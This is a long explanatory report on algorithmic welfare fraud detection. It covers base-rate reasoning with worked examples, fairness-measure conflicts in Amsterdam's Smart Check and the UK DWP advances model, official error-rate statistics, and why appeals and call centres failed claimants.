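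The court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028. A permanent replacement is on hold until the judgment because the department based its proposal on the rules now before the court.

### Indiana's targets for speed

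Indiana's problem was how the state measured its contractor. In 2006 it signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with a group of companies led by IBM. The new system moved applications for food assistance, Medicaid and cash aid from local caseworkers to call centres and a central document office. The contract set targets for processing applications on time, so speed became a proxy for good service. Refusing an application meets a deadline as well as approving it does, and may take less work if a document is missing.

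Fast decisions served people badly if they had trouble supplying paperwork or the office had lost their documents. The state could refuse them for "failure to cooperate", even if they had tried to comply. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. Some of those applicants would not have qualified, so the increase does not measure wrongful denials. The governor cancelled the contract in 2009. In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court ruled that the state had violated due process by citing a failure to cooperate without telling applicants which document was missing.

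## How does an assumed fraud rate change who is accused?

An office that checks claims for fraud should trust a positive result more when the check is accurate and when fraud is common among the people it checks. An office that greatly overestimates how common fraud is will treat weak evidence as near proof. The Dutch anti-fraud managers assumed that 80 per cent of the parents in a suspect group were in the wrong.

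### What a flag is worth

Suppose the heating grant has spread from Mara's town to the whole country, and 100,000 households claim it. Of these, 1,000 are cheating and 99,000 are honest, so the base rate (the share of claimants who are cheating) is 1 per cent. The office runs an automatic check on every claim, which flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and 5 per cent of honest ones (its false positive rate).

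| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Mara is honest, but the check flags her anyway. It has flagged 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, and the office cannot tell which group hers is in. The office knows only that 15 per cent of the 5,850 flagged claims are fraudulent, a share called the check's precision. The check wrongly flags only one honest claim in 20, but there are so many honest claims that wrong flags outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

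Bayes' rule is the same calculation with proportions instead of counts. Call the base rate *p*, the sensitivity *s* and the false positive rate *f*. Out of *N* claims, the check flags *N × p × s* fraudulent ones and *N × (1 − p) × f* honest ones. To get the precision, divide the first number by the sum of both, which cancels *N*:

*probability of fraud given a flag = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)*

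In the example, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15 per cent.

The 5 per cent chance that the check flags an honest person is different from the chance that Mara, having been flagged, is honest. Confusing the two is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a blood test that matches 5 per cent of people by coincidence. If there was a 1 per cent chance before the test that the defendant left the blood, a match raises it to about 17 per cent, not 95. The flag is still a good reason to look at Mara's claim, because the claim is now 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random.

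The same rule is easier to use with odds. The check is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one (90 per cent against 5 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15 per cent. A second flag from an equally accurate check would raise them to 324 to 99, a probability of 77 per cent, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated tax record, the second flag adds no evidence of fraud.

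### The same flag with an 80 per cent prior

The office does not know the base rate, so it has to assume one, called its fraud prior. If it assumes 80 per cent, the formula gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.01), and Mara appears about 99 per cent likely to have committed fraud. The assumption changes neither the check nor the claimants, so 4,950 of the 5,850 people flagged are still honest, but the office expects only about 80 to be.

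| Assumed fraud rate | Apparent certainty of a flag | Wrong flags the office expects | Actual wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| 5% | 49% | About 3,000 | 4,950 |
| 20% | 82% | About 1,060 | 4,950 |
| 80% | 99% | About 80 | 4,950 |

The prior also affects people the check does not flag. With a 1 per cent prior, an unflagged claimant has about a 0.1 per cent chance of cheating. With an 80 per cent prior, the chance appears to be 30 per cent, so Mara could pass the check and still be a suspect.

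The office could notice its mistake, because if 80 per cent of claimants were cheating, the check should have flagged 73,000 claims instead of 5,850. But officials who are confident in the 80 per cent figure may conclude that the check is missing most of the fraud.

An office may believe that 80 per cent of a particular group cheat, even though few offices would assume this of all claimants. Suppose Mara and 1,999 other people got help with their forms from the same advice centre, and the office hears a rumour that the centre tells people to lie. It assumes that 80 per cent of the centre's clients are cheating and 1 per cent of everyone else. If the check flags both Mara and a neighbour who filled in an identical form at home, the office will think Mara is almost certainly guilty and her neighbour is probably innocent, only because Mara got help from the centre.

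If the rumour is false and the centre's clients cheat at the usual rate, the check flags 18 cheats and 99 honest people. The office would expect only one or two of these 117 to be honest. Even if the rumour is partly true and 10 per cent of the clients cheat, a third of the people flagged will be honest.

Using information about groups can be reasonable, since almost all evidence involves comparing a person with others like them. But it makes honest members of a suspect group easier to convict than other people on the same evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes can be seen as unfair. It is also often unclear which group to use, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Mara is a client of the advice centre, a cleaner and, let's say, someone who has claimed for years without an error, and each of these groups may have a different fraud rate.

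A well-known legal puzzle also involves a figure of 80 per cent. A bus hits Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind, in a town where the Blue Bus company owns 80 per cent of the buses. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so that figure alone would seem to be enough for her to win against Blue Bus. Most people think she should not win on that basis. One explanation is that a court should not find against someone when evidence it would reasonably expect to see is missing. This explanation fits benefits cases well, because the office could have asked Mara's employer for her payslips. Some philosophers think the reluctance is a bias, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable too. But their argument depends on the statistic being true, and the Dutch figure was a guess.

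### How certain should an office be before it acts?

The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *q* be the probability that Mara is cheating, given all the evidence. If the office accuses her, the expected cost is *(1 − q) × C_FP*, where *C_FP* is the cost of a false accusation. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *q × C_FN*, where *C_FN* is the cost of a missed fraud. The office should accuse her only if the first cost is lower, which means:

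*q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)*

If a false accusation is as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, which may be appropriate for a criminal trial, the threshold is 90 per cent. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. Mara's flag, at 15 per cent, is below all three.

Suppose a missed fraud counts as 1 unit of harm and a false accusation counts as 20. If the office accuses nobody, it misses 1,000 frauds, for a total of 1,000 units. If it accuses everyone the check flags, it misses only 100 frauds but makes 4,950 false accusations, for a total of 99,100 units.

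The office can also do something less drastic, such as asking Mara for a payslip. If an unnecessary request does only a twentieth as much harm as a missed fraud, the threshold falls to about 5 per cent, and her flag easily meets it. Her flag can therefore justify asking for a payslip but not sending a bill, provided that the office does not treat a missing reply as proof of fraud.

If the office gives no weight to the harm of false accusations, its threshold for accusing someone falls to zero, and any chance of fraud would justify an accusation, even against people who passed the check. An office judged by money recovered has an even worse incentive, because it in effect counts false accusations as a benefit.

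Requiring a high level of certainty before accusing anyone does not protect people if the assumed fraud rate is wrong. Officials who require 95 per cent certainty may sincerely believe they are being careful. But if they assume that 80 per cent of claimants cheat, they will still accuse Mara, because her flag will make it appear 99 per cent certain that she cheated.

The formula leaves out the benefits of correct decisions, and legal scholars disagree about whether the standard of proof should depend on the stakes. The ratio of 20 to 1 is only an illustration, since there is no agreed way to compare the loss of a family's home with money lost to fraud. But any office that acts on a flag implicitly chooses a ratio. Accusing people at 15 per cent certainty makes sense only if a false accusation is less than about a fifth as bad as a missed fraud.

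### Why measured fraud rates mislead

An office that measures fraud to avoid a bad prior can still easily get the rate wrong, especially if it counts mistakes as fraud. The Dutch House of Representatives found that officials had been too quick to view errors as fraud. Suppose 4,000 of the 99,000 honest households were overpaid because they misunderstood the form. An office that records every overpayment as fraud will report a rate of 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If it uses that figure as its prior, it will calculate a 49 per cent chance that a flagged household committed fraud.

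Another problem is that an office learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) gives the example of bail, where a judge has to release a defendant for the court to find out whether they would return for trial. Medicine has long had a similar problem, called verification bias, because doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses both problems.

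Suppose the heating office investigates all 5,850 flagged claims and never makes a mistake. It finds 900 frauds and reports that 15 per cent of the claims it investigated were fraudulent. That figure is correct, but it is 15 times the rate among all claimants. If the office uses 15 per cent as its prior the next year, a newly flagged claim will appear 77 per cent likely to be fraudulent. That probability would be right if two independent checks had flagged the claim, but the office has run only one. It has counted the same evidence twice, because the 15 per cent figure came from claims that were already flagged.

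Careful investigations would reveal the problem, since they would again find that only 15 per cent of the flags were right. But the office might stop investigating and record 77 per cent of its flags as fraud. If it then uses that figure as its next prior, the following year's flags will appear to be 98 per cent certain, even though the amount of fraud has not changed.

Selective investigation can also hide fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurers that investigate only the claims their model rates most suspicious. In simulations, this approach could fail to learn which features predicted fraud, even over time. If the model wrongly rates one type of claim as safe, the insurer may never investigate those claims and find the evidence that would correct it. Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random,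 with a higher chance of choosing more suspicious ones. The model then learned correctly in simulations, though they conjecture rather than prove the general conditions for this.

A simpler solution is to investigate some claims at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of US tax audits, found that even a 10 per cent random sample could reduce the bias in estimates by a factor of more than 2.5. Random checks take staff time and inconvenience honest people, but without them an office has little basis for the fraud rate it assumes. It is hard to correct the figures afterwards, especially if officials chose cases using information they did not record.

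### Official estimates in the UK and the US

Both countries publish estimates based on samples of benefit cases rather than on cases investigators found suspicious. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays about 24 million people. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (DWP, 2026) estimates that the department overpaid 3.2 per cent of its spending, or £9.9 billion, in the year ending March 2026. It attributes 2.2 percentage points to fraud, 0.6 to claimants' mistakes and 0.4 to officials' mistakes.

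| Programme | Overpaid, share of spending | Underpaid, share of spending | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DWP benefits | 3.2% | 0.4% | 2.2% of spending, including suspected fraud |
| Universal Credit (UK) | 8.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% of spending, including suspected fraud |
| State Pension (UK) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% of spending |
| Unemployment insurance (US) | 12.65% | 0.50% | Less than half of improper payments |
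| SNAP food assistance (US) | 10.62%, combined with underpayments | Included in the combined rate | Not measured by this rate |

These rates measure money, so an office could not use them directly as the share of people who cheat. On Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, overpayments made up 8.5 per cent of the money but affected 21 per cent of claims. The rates also vary greatly between benefits, so an office that applied the overall fraud rate to pensioners would suspect far too many of them.

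DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and could reasonably be expected to know that it mattered. There must also be evidence or suspicion of fraudulent intent. DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) states that the estimates are "not a measure of proven fraud".

Reviewers checked a random sample of 13,043 claims, which largely avoids the selective labels problem, but DWP still has to decide what counts as fraud. If a claimant does not take part in the review or send the requested evidence, DWP stops the claim and normally assumes fraud. This is partly reasonable, because someone hiding income has a reason not to send bank statements, but people also fail to reply for innocent reasons, as happened in Michigan. DWP looks at these cases again after four months. It recently stopped counting them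 as fraud when people returned to Universal Credit and supplied the missing evidence, which lowered the previous year's fraud estimate by £130 million.

The American figures mostly describe payment errors. For unemployment insurance, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* reports overpayments of $4.6 billion in the 2025 reporting year. An improper payment is any payment that should not have been made or was for the wrong amount, whatever the reason, and the department says most are not due to fraud. A state that used 12.65 per cent as its assumed fraud rate would therefore greatly overestimate fraud.

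SNAP helps people with low incomes buy food. Its error rate combines overpayments and underpayments, which totalled $10.1 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). USDA (2025) described the previous year's rate as "not a measure of program fraud". But states with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of their benefit costs, in most cases from as early as October 2027.

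The main SNAP rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly refused, because the government measures those mistakes separately. A finance expert quoted in Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* warns that a state could improve its rate while an eligible family goes without food assistance. DWP's sample also leaves out people DWP refused. DWP thinks this makes little difference, but underpayments of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would rise by about £305 million in its extreme scenario. That scenario assumes that everyone DWP refused would appeal and win as often as current appellants do, which DWP considers implausible.

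## Do machine-learned fraud scores do better?

A computer that learns from past cases can weigh far more details than an official can, and anyone with the records can count its mistakes. These are good reasons to hope a machine-learned score would find fraud more reliably than Robodebt's averages or a Dutch manager's guess of 80 per cent. Results so far are mixed. A British model finds fraud about three times as often as random checks do, but a model that Amsterdam designed with great care was hardly better than the city's caseworkers. Rotterdam and the French family benefits agency never tested whether their models were biased.

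### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its own staff. Most of what is known about the result comes from Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who requested the city's records in early 2023. The city handed over its documents and code at once, and later ran the journalists' tests on real cases that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

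Before Smart Check, staff screened each application and passed doubtful ones to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Smart Check took over the screening. It used 15 pieces of information to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", and sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The inputs did not include gender or ethnic background, although the designers knew that other inputs could act as proxies for them. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score.

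The city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had labelled the application "investigation worthy" in more than half of these, although they normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect foreign applicants, the model could have learned the same bias.

For the first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

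Caseworkers' mistakes also fell unevenly across groups, but in a different pattern. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with only Dutch nationality apparently more often than foreigners. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the staff it was meant to replace.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The city measured bias by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures gave different answers about the same model:

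| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, since flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The figures imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the others counted as worth investigating, and this difference in base rates causes the conflict.

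Suppose the heating office checks 100 claims from homeowners and 100 from tenants. It has overpaid 20 of the homeowners and 50 of the tenants. Its check flags 80 per cent of overpaid claims and 20 per cent of correct ones in both groups.

| | Homeowners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 20 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 80 | 50 |
| Overpaid claims flagged | 16 | 40 |
| Correct claims flagged | 16 | 10 |
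| Share of correct claims flagged | 20% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 20% |

The check seems fair in one respect, because tenants and homeowners with correct claims are equally likely to be flagged. However, half of the homeowners' flags are wrong, compared with a fifth of the tenants', so an official who gives every flag the same weight will be too hard on homeowners. The check is also unfair to homeowners on Amsterdam's measure, because it wrongly flags 16 of them and only 10 tenants.

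The office could improve the check for homeowners until it wrongly flagged only four of them. One flag in five would then be wrong in both groups. But the check would flag 5 per cent of homeowners with correct claims and 20 per cent of tenants with correct claims, so an innocent tenant would be four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent homeowner.

The general reason is visible in a rearranged form of Bayes' rule. With *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of overpaid claims flagged and *f* for the share of correct claims flagged:

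*wrong flags per right flag = (f / s) × (1 − p) / p*

The last term is 4 for homeowners and 1 for tenants. If *f* and *s* are the same for both groups, homeowners get four times as many wrong flags for each right one as tenants do. The office can equalise *f*, *s* and this ratio only if the base rates are equal or the check never flags a correct claim.

An imperfect check cannot treat both groups equally on every measure, but better evidence can shrink several gaps at once. If the office obtained everyone's payslips, it would wrongly flag few people in either group. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

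The base rates may also be wrong. Amsterdam's rates of 47 and 60 per cent depended on investigators' judgments about which applications deserved attention, so part of the gap could reflect how investigators treated foreign applicants in the past.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the opposite for cases that did not warrant investigation. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion in the training data.

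By the city's measure, this worked. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and it looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed considerably more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting by nationality widened that gap. The city tried to correct only the nationality bias.

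The City of Amsterdam then used its public register of algorithms to announce a pilot. The city expected the model to treat groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics and to judge applications better than a staff member. From June to August 2023 the model screened every new application, and its flags now led to real investigations.

The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but in the pilot it mostly increased them, and investigators were hardly more likely to find a problem than under the old process. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city announced in late November that it was shelving the project.

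The model flagged too many ordinary applicants for investigation, probably because more than half of the cases it learned from were worth investigating. The city could have raised the threshold above 0.56.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. The pilot lasted only three months, so it may be partly due to chance. The new pattern also resembled the caseworkers' own mistakes, which had affected women and Dutch applicants more heavily. Since staff decided which flags were wrong, the figures may partly reflect differences in how they judged each group.

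The comparison with caseworkers is limited because the model replaced their screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare both methods on the same applications. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures when it reran the analysis, although the main results held.

According to a Pulitzer Center feature on the project, Amsterdam had invested a great deal of time and money and followed the emerging advice on responsible AI. One failed pilot does not prove that a fair model is impossible. But an earlier test on old applications had not predicted how the model would behave in the pilot, so an agency cannot rely on such a test alone. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that agencies should address the deeper causes of discrimination instead of optimising a model afterwards. She also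 suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

### Rotterdam, France and Sweden

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. According to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023), the city agreed to give journalists the outline of its algorithm and accidentally included the training data. The journalists could therefore examine a fraud score in far more detail than most agencies allow.

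The model's inputs included people's mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke, according to Lighthouse Reports. The model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can be a proxy for ethnicity (*rotterdam risk score* summarises the findings). Someone who knows how a model calculates its scores can change one characteristic, such as language skill, and see whether the score rises, but finding out how many people the city investigated without good reason requires checking the outcomes, as Amsterdam did. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

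France's family benefits agency, CNAF, decides whose claims to check by scoring the households it pays. Low income and unemployment raise the score. CNAF confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. In October 2024, 15 organisations, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminated against people in poverty and used far too much personal data.

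High scores for poorer households may be accurate. In many countries, people with low incomes get benefits that depend on monthly earnings, and those payments are easier to get wrong than a flat-rate pension. But even an accurate score could direct most fraud checks at the people least able to cope with a suspended payment.

Sweden's social insurance agency used a machine-learned score to select parents claiming a benefit for staying home with a sick child. In 2024, an investigation involving the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people of foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

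### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face meeting. After it moved applications online, auditors reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in a year and a half, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

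In 2021 DWP introduced a model to score requests before payment. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests and predicts which new ones have a high risk of fraud. An employee reviews the high-risk requests and decides whether to pay them. DWP has not published the full list of inputs, and it withheld information from 17 fields of the model's official transparency record because it thought the details could help fraudsters.

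DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred them and how often those referrals were correct, meaning an employee refused the advance. A ratio of 1 between two groups means they were treated alike.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
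|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, although referrals of the older group were correct little more than half as often. The figures were even more extreme for people over 65, but that group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. DWP acknowledged that the model was working less well than expected for these groups and said it would retrain the model.

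DWP was satisfied with the results for couples and people who had reported an illness, because the model referred them less often and those referrals were less likely to be correct. But this test is weak because it ignores how much lower each rate was. A referral of a couple was correct only about a quarter as often as a referral of a single person, which suggests that the model should have referred couples even less.

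The nationality figures show the conflict between fairness measures in a system that is still running. Referrals were about equally likely to be correct for UK and non-UK nationals, so the model was fair by that measure. But non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred, which made the model unfair by the measure Amsterdam chose. DWP gave this disparity as one of its reasons for retraining.

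Nationality is apparently not an input. DWP assured the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, of this, including during a site visit. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concluded that the safeguards were effective, but the evidence is classified. Even if the assurance is right, the difference in referrals means other inputs are probably acting as proxies for nationality.

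DWP could not test for bias by race, sex or disability because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about these characteristics. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. An earlier internal analysis had found statistically significant disparities, but DWP reported "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*).

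The strongest evidence for the model is a comparison with random checks. DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests, including ones the model rated as low risk. Requests that the model rated as high risk were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the random sample. This is a better test than most agencies have published, because the sample reveals fraud that the model misses.

DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between nothing and £60 million out of £0.8 billion, or at most 7.5 per cent. If the share of fraudulent requests was similar, then even at 2.9 times that rate, no more than about 22 per cent of the model's referrals would have been right. This is a rough estimate, since it applies a share of money to a number of people, but it suggests that most of the people the model referred were entitled to their advance.

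The savings were modest too. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, DWP reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years by flagging about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. It credited its wider set of controls with preventing far more fraud.

### Choosing claims for review in the UK

DWP has also used risk scores to choose housing benefit claims for review. The Guardian reported in 2024 that about two thirds of the claims the software marked as high risk over three years were correct, so more than 200,000 people went through a review although nothing was wrong with their claims.

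A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, checks existing Universal Credit claims and will eventually reach millions of people. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022) shows that staff began with randomly selected claims and then moved to claims picked by risk rules. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so four out of five were correct.

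That is close to what random selection might have found. In DWP's random sample for the following year, 21 per cent of Universal Credit claims were overpaid. The figures are not fully comparable, because they come from different years and the sample normally counts a failure to respond as fraud. Targeted reviews may also find larger overpayments. The reviews saved an estimated £581 million over three years, 11 per cent more than DWP had expected. But if the selection rules barely increase the chance of finding an error, most of the savings come from the number of reviews, not the targeting.

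So a learned model could do better. In November 2026 DWP was testing one to choose Universal Credit claims for review, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports. DWP said staff would still make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants. A useful test would compare its selections with those made by the existing rules and with a random sample, and would measure how many correct claims it sends for review as well as how much money it saves.

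### Is being selected a decision?

Agencies often defend these models by pointing out that a score only selects cases for a person to review. DWP calls human review of advances the "ultimate safeguard".

This is a fairly good defence of the advances model. DWP does not tell the employee that a model referred the request or what score it gave, and it mixes in random cases so that staff do not assume every request is suspicious. Dutch officials, by contrast, knew that the applications they reviewed had high scores. If the employee approves a referred request, the applicant typically gets the money one day later than someone the model did not refer. This is a median, so half of the delays could be longer, and even a short wait matters to someone who has asked for an advance to buy food.

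The defence is much weaker if the agency stops payments during the review. In *Risky business*, Stevens describes how DWP flagged people as a high fraud risk and suspended their Universal Credit for months. One MP, Kate Osamor, had heard from 29 constituents with suspended payments. They lost their income before anyone had decided whether they had done anything wrong. After complaints from claimants and politicians, DWP stopped routinely suspending claims flagged by its AI system (*Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*). Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told Big Issue that a suspension could be devastating whether a person or a computer had caused it.

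A review can do serious harm even if payments continue. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes Jane, a 64-year-old whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly from August 2024. DWP knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts, and was told that distress over the first review had led her to attempt suicide. It started another review less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to wait at least six months, and launched a further one in November 2026. After a watchdog upheld her second complaint, DWP apologised and told her she would face no more reviews.

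Jane's case shows why an agency cannot assume that a review is harmless, although there is no evidence that a model selected her, and her first review did lead to a demand for nearly £2,000. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had gone through a Targeted Case Review and concluded that the programme raised significant questions about fair process. The sample is too small to show how common serious harm is.

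Selection also affects who ends up with a debt. Suppose Mara and her neighbour both made the same mistake on their forms, and the office's model flags only Mara. An official reviews her claim fairly and correctly bills her for 100, while the neighbour keeps the money. If the model flags tenants more often than homeowners, tenants will have to repay a larger share of their mistakes, even if every review is perfect. Where penalties are as severe as they were in the Netherlands, a family could lose its home because of that difference.

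The distinction between selection and decision can also limit what the public learns. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister answered that DWP did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). The answer may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to staff who decide whether to pay. But this narrow definition lets DWP send thousands of people for extra checks without telling Parliament how many had done nothing wrong.

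## Why did appeals not stop the harm?

Appeals did not stop the harm because most people never reached a hearing and a win usually corrected only one person's case. Most people in these cases had some right to appeal, and those who used it often won. In Australia, tribunal members ruled against Robodebt about 210 times.

### Why most people never reached a hearing

Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the effort of dealing with a government programme, which includes learning how it works, complying with its rules, and coping with the stress. Some now also count the effort of getting mistakes corrected. Carney notes that these burdens are likely to fall hardest on people with the fewest resources, and that governments sometimes create them deliberately. Studies have shown that these burdens keep Australians from getting benefits, but have not yet shown how much they keep people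 from appealing.

To appeal, a person has to know there is something to appeal. In Michigan, many people never saw the notice. In Australia, the problem was partly legal. People could appeal only against a formal "decision", and the department did not have to tell them about their appeal rights until it had made one. According to Carney, the department deliberately avoided making these decisions and delayed them when people pressed for one. Tom, who owed nothing but got a bill for A$2,600, could therefore have argued with officials for months without getting a decision he could take to a tribunal.

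He would also have needed to know how the department calculated the debt. By early 2018 Australians who followed the news knew that a computer was raising the debts, but the government kept the details secret. Even Peter Hanks, an experienced barrister in the two Federal Court challenges, and the legal aid lawyers he worked with did not know exactly how the method worked.

Knowing about the error did not help people who lacked the records to prove it, such as payslips from five years earlier. Delay made this worse. Before Tom could go to the tribunal, he had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider and then ask a more senior officer for a review, although the law required only the senior officer's review. The department allowed itself 49 days for an internal review and sometimes took much longer.

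Benefit claimants could appeal to the tribunal for free, but an appeal could still seem risky or pointless if the agency kept collecting the disputed debt during the appeal. Grant Bauserman protested to Michigan's agency on time and still lost his tax refund. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia's benefits agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery to continue. It is unclear how many people gave up because they feared the consequences.

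### When nobody answers the phone

Some people tried to use their rights and could not get through. The best evidence comes from Missouri, where applicants for SNAP food assistance must complete an interview within 30 days of applying. The state sent applicants a letter asking them to call rather than scheduling the interviews, but its call centres were so busy that one person called ten times in three days. At the worst point, about half of all refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that these failures violated due process.

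These people were applying for benefits, but people disputing a decision often depend on a similar phone line, as they did in Michigan, where staff rarely answered.

In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) modelled Missouri's call centres using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In their model, new applicants queue for a limited number of staff. Those who lose patience hang up, then call back within hours, call back days later, or give up. Some who get through have to call again because they need more documents. Successful applicants return to the queue months later to renew their benefits.

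A simplified version without renewals shows why patience does not solve the problem. Suppose the heating office must interview every applicant by phone. Each day 100 households apply, but staff can complete only 60 interviews. Once the queue has stopped growing, the number of households that give up each day is:

*households lost = new applicants − completed interviews = 100 − 60 = 40*

If callers were more patient, the queue would be longer, but the office would still lose 40 households a day. It can reduce that number only by completing more interviews or requiring fewer.

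Repeated calls also make it harder to tell how many staff an office needs. Erlang-A, a standard formula for staffing call centres, assumes that callers who hang up never call back, so each hang-up reduces the workload. But people who need money for food usually do call back. One Missouri centre received about 2,930 calls a day, of which the model attributed only about 620 to new applicants. The rest were redials, follow-ups and renewals.

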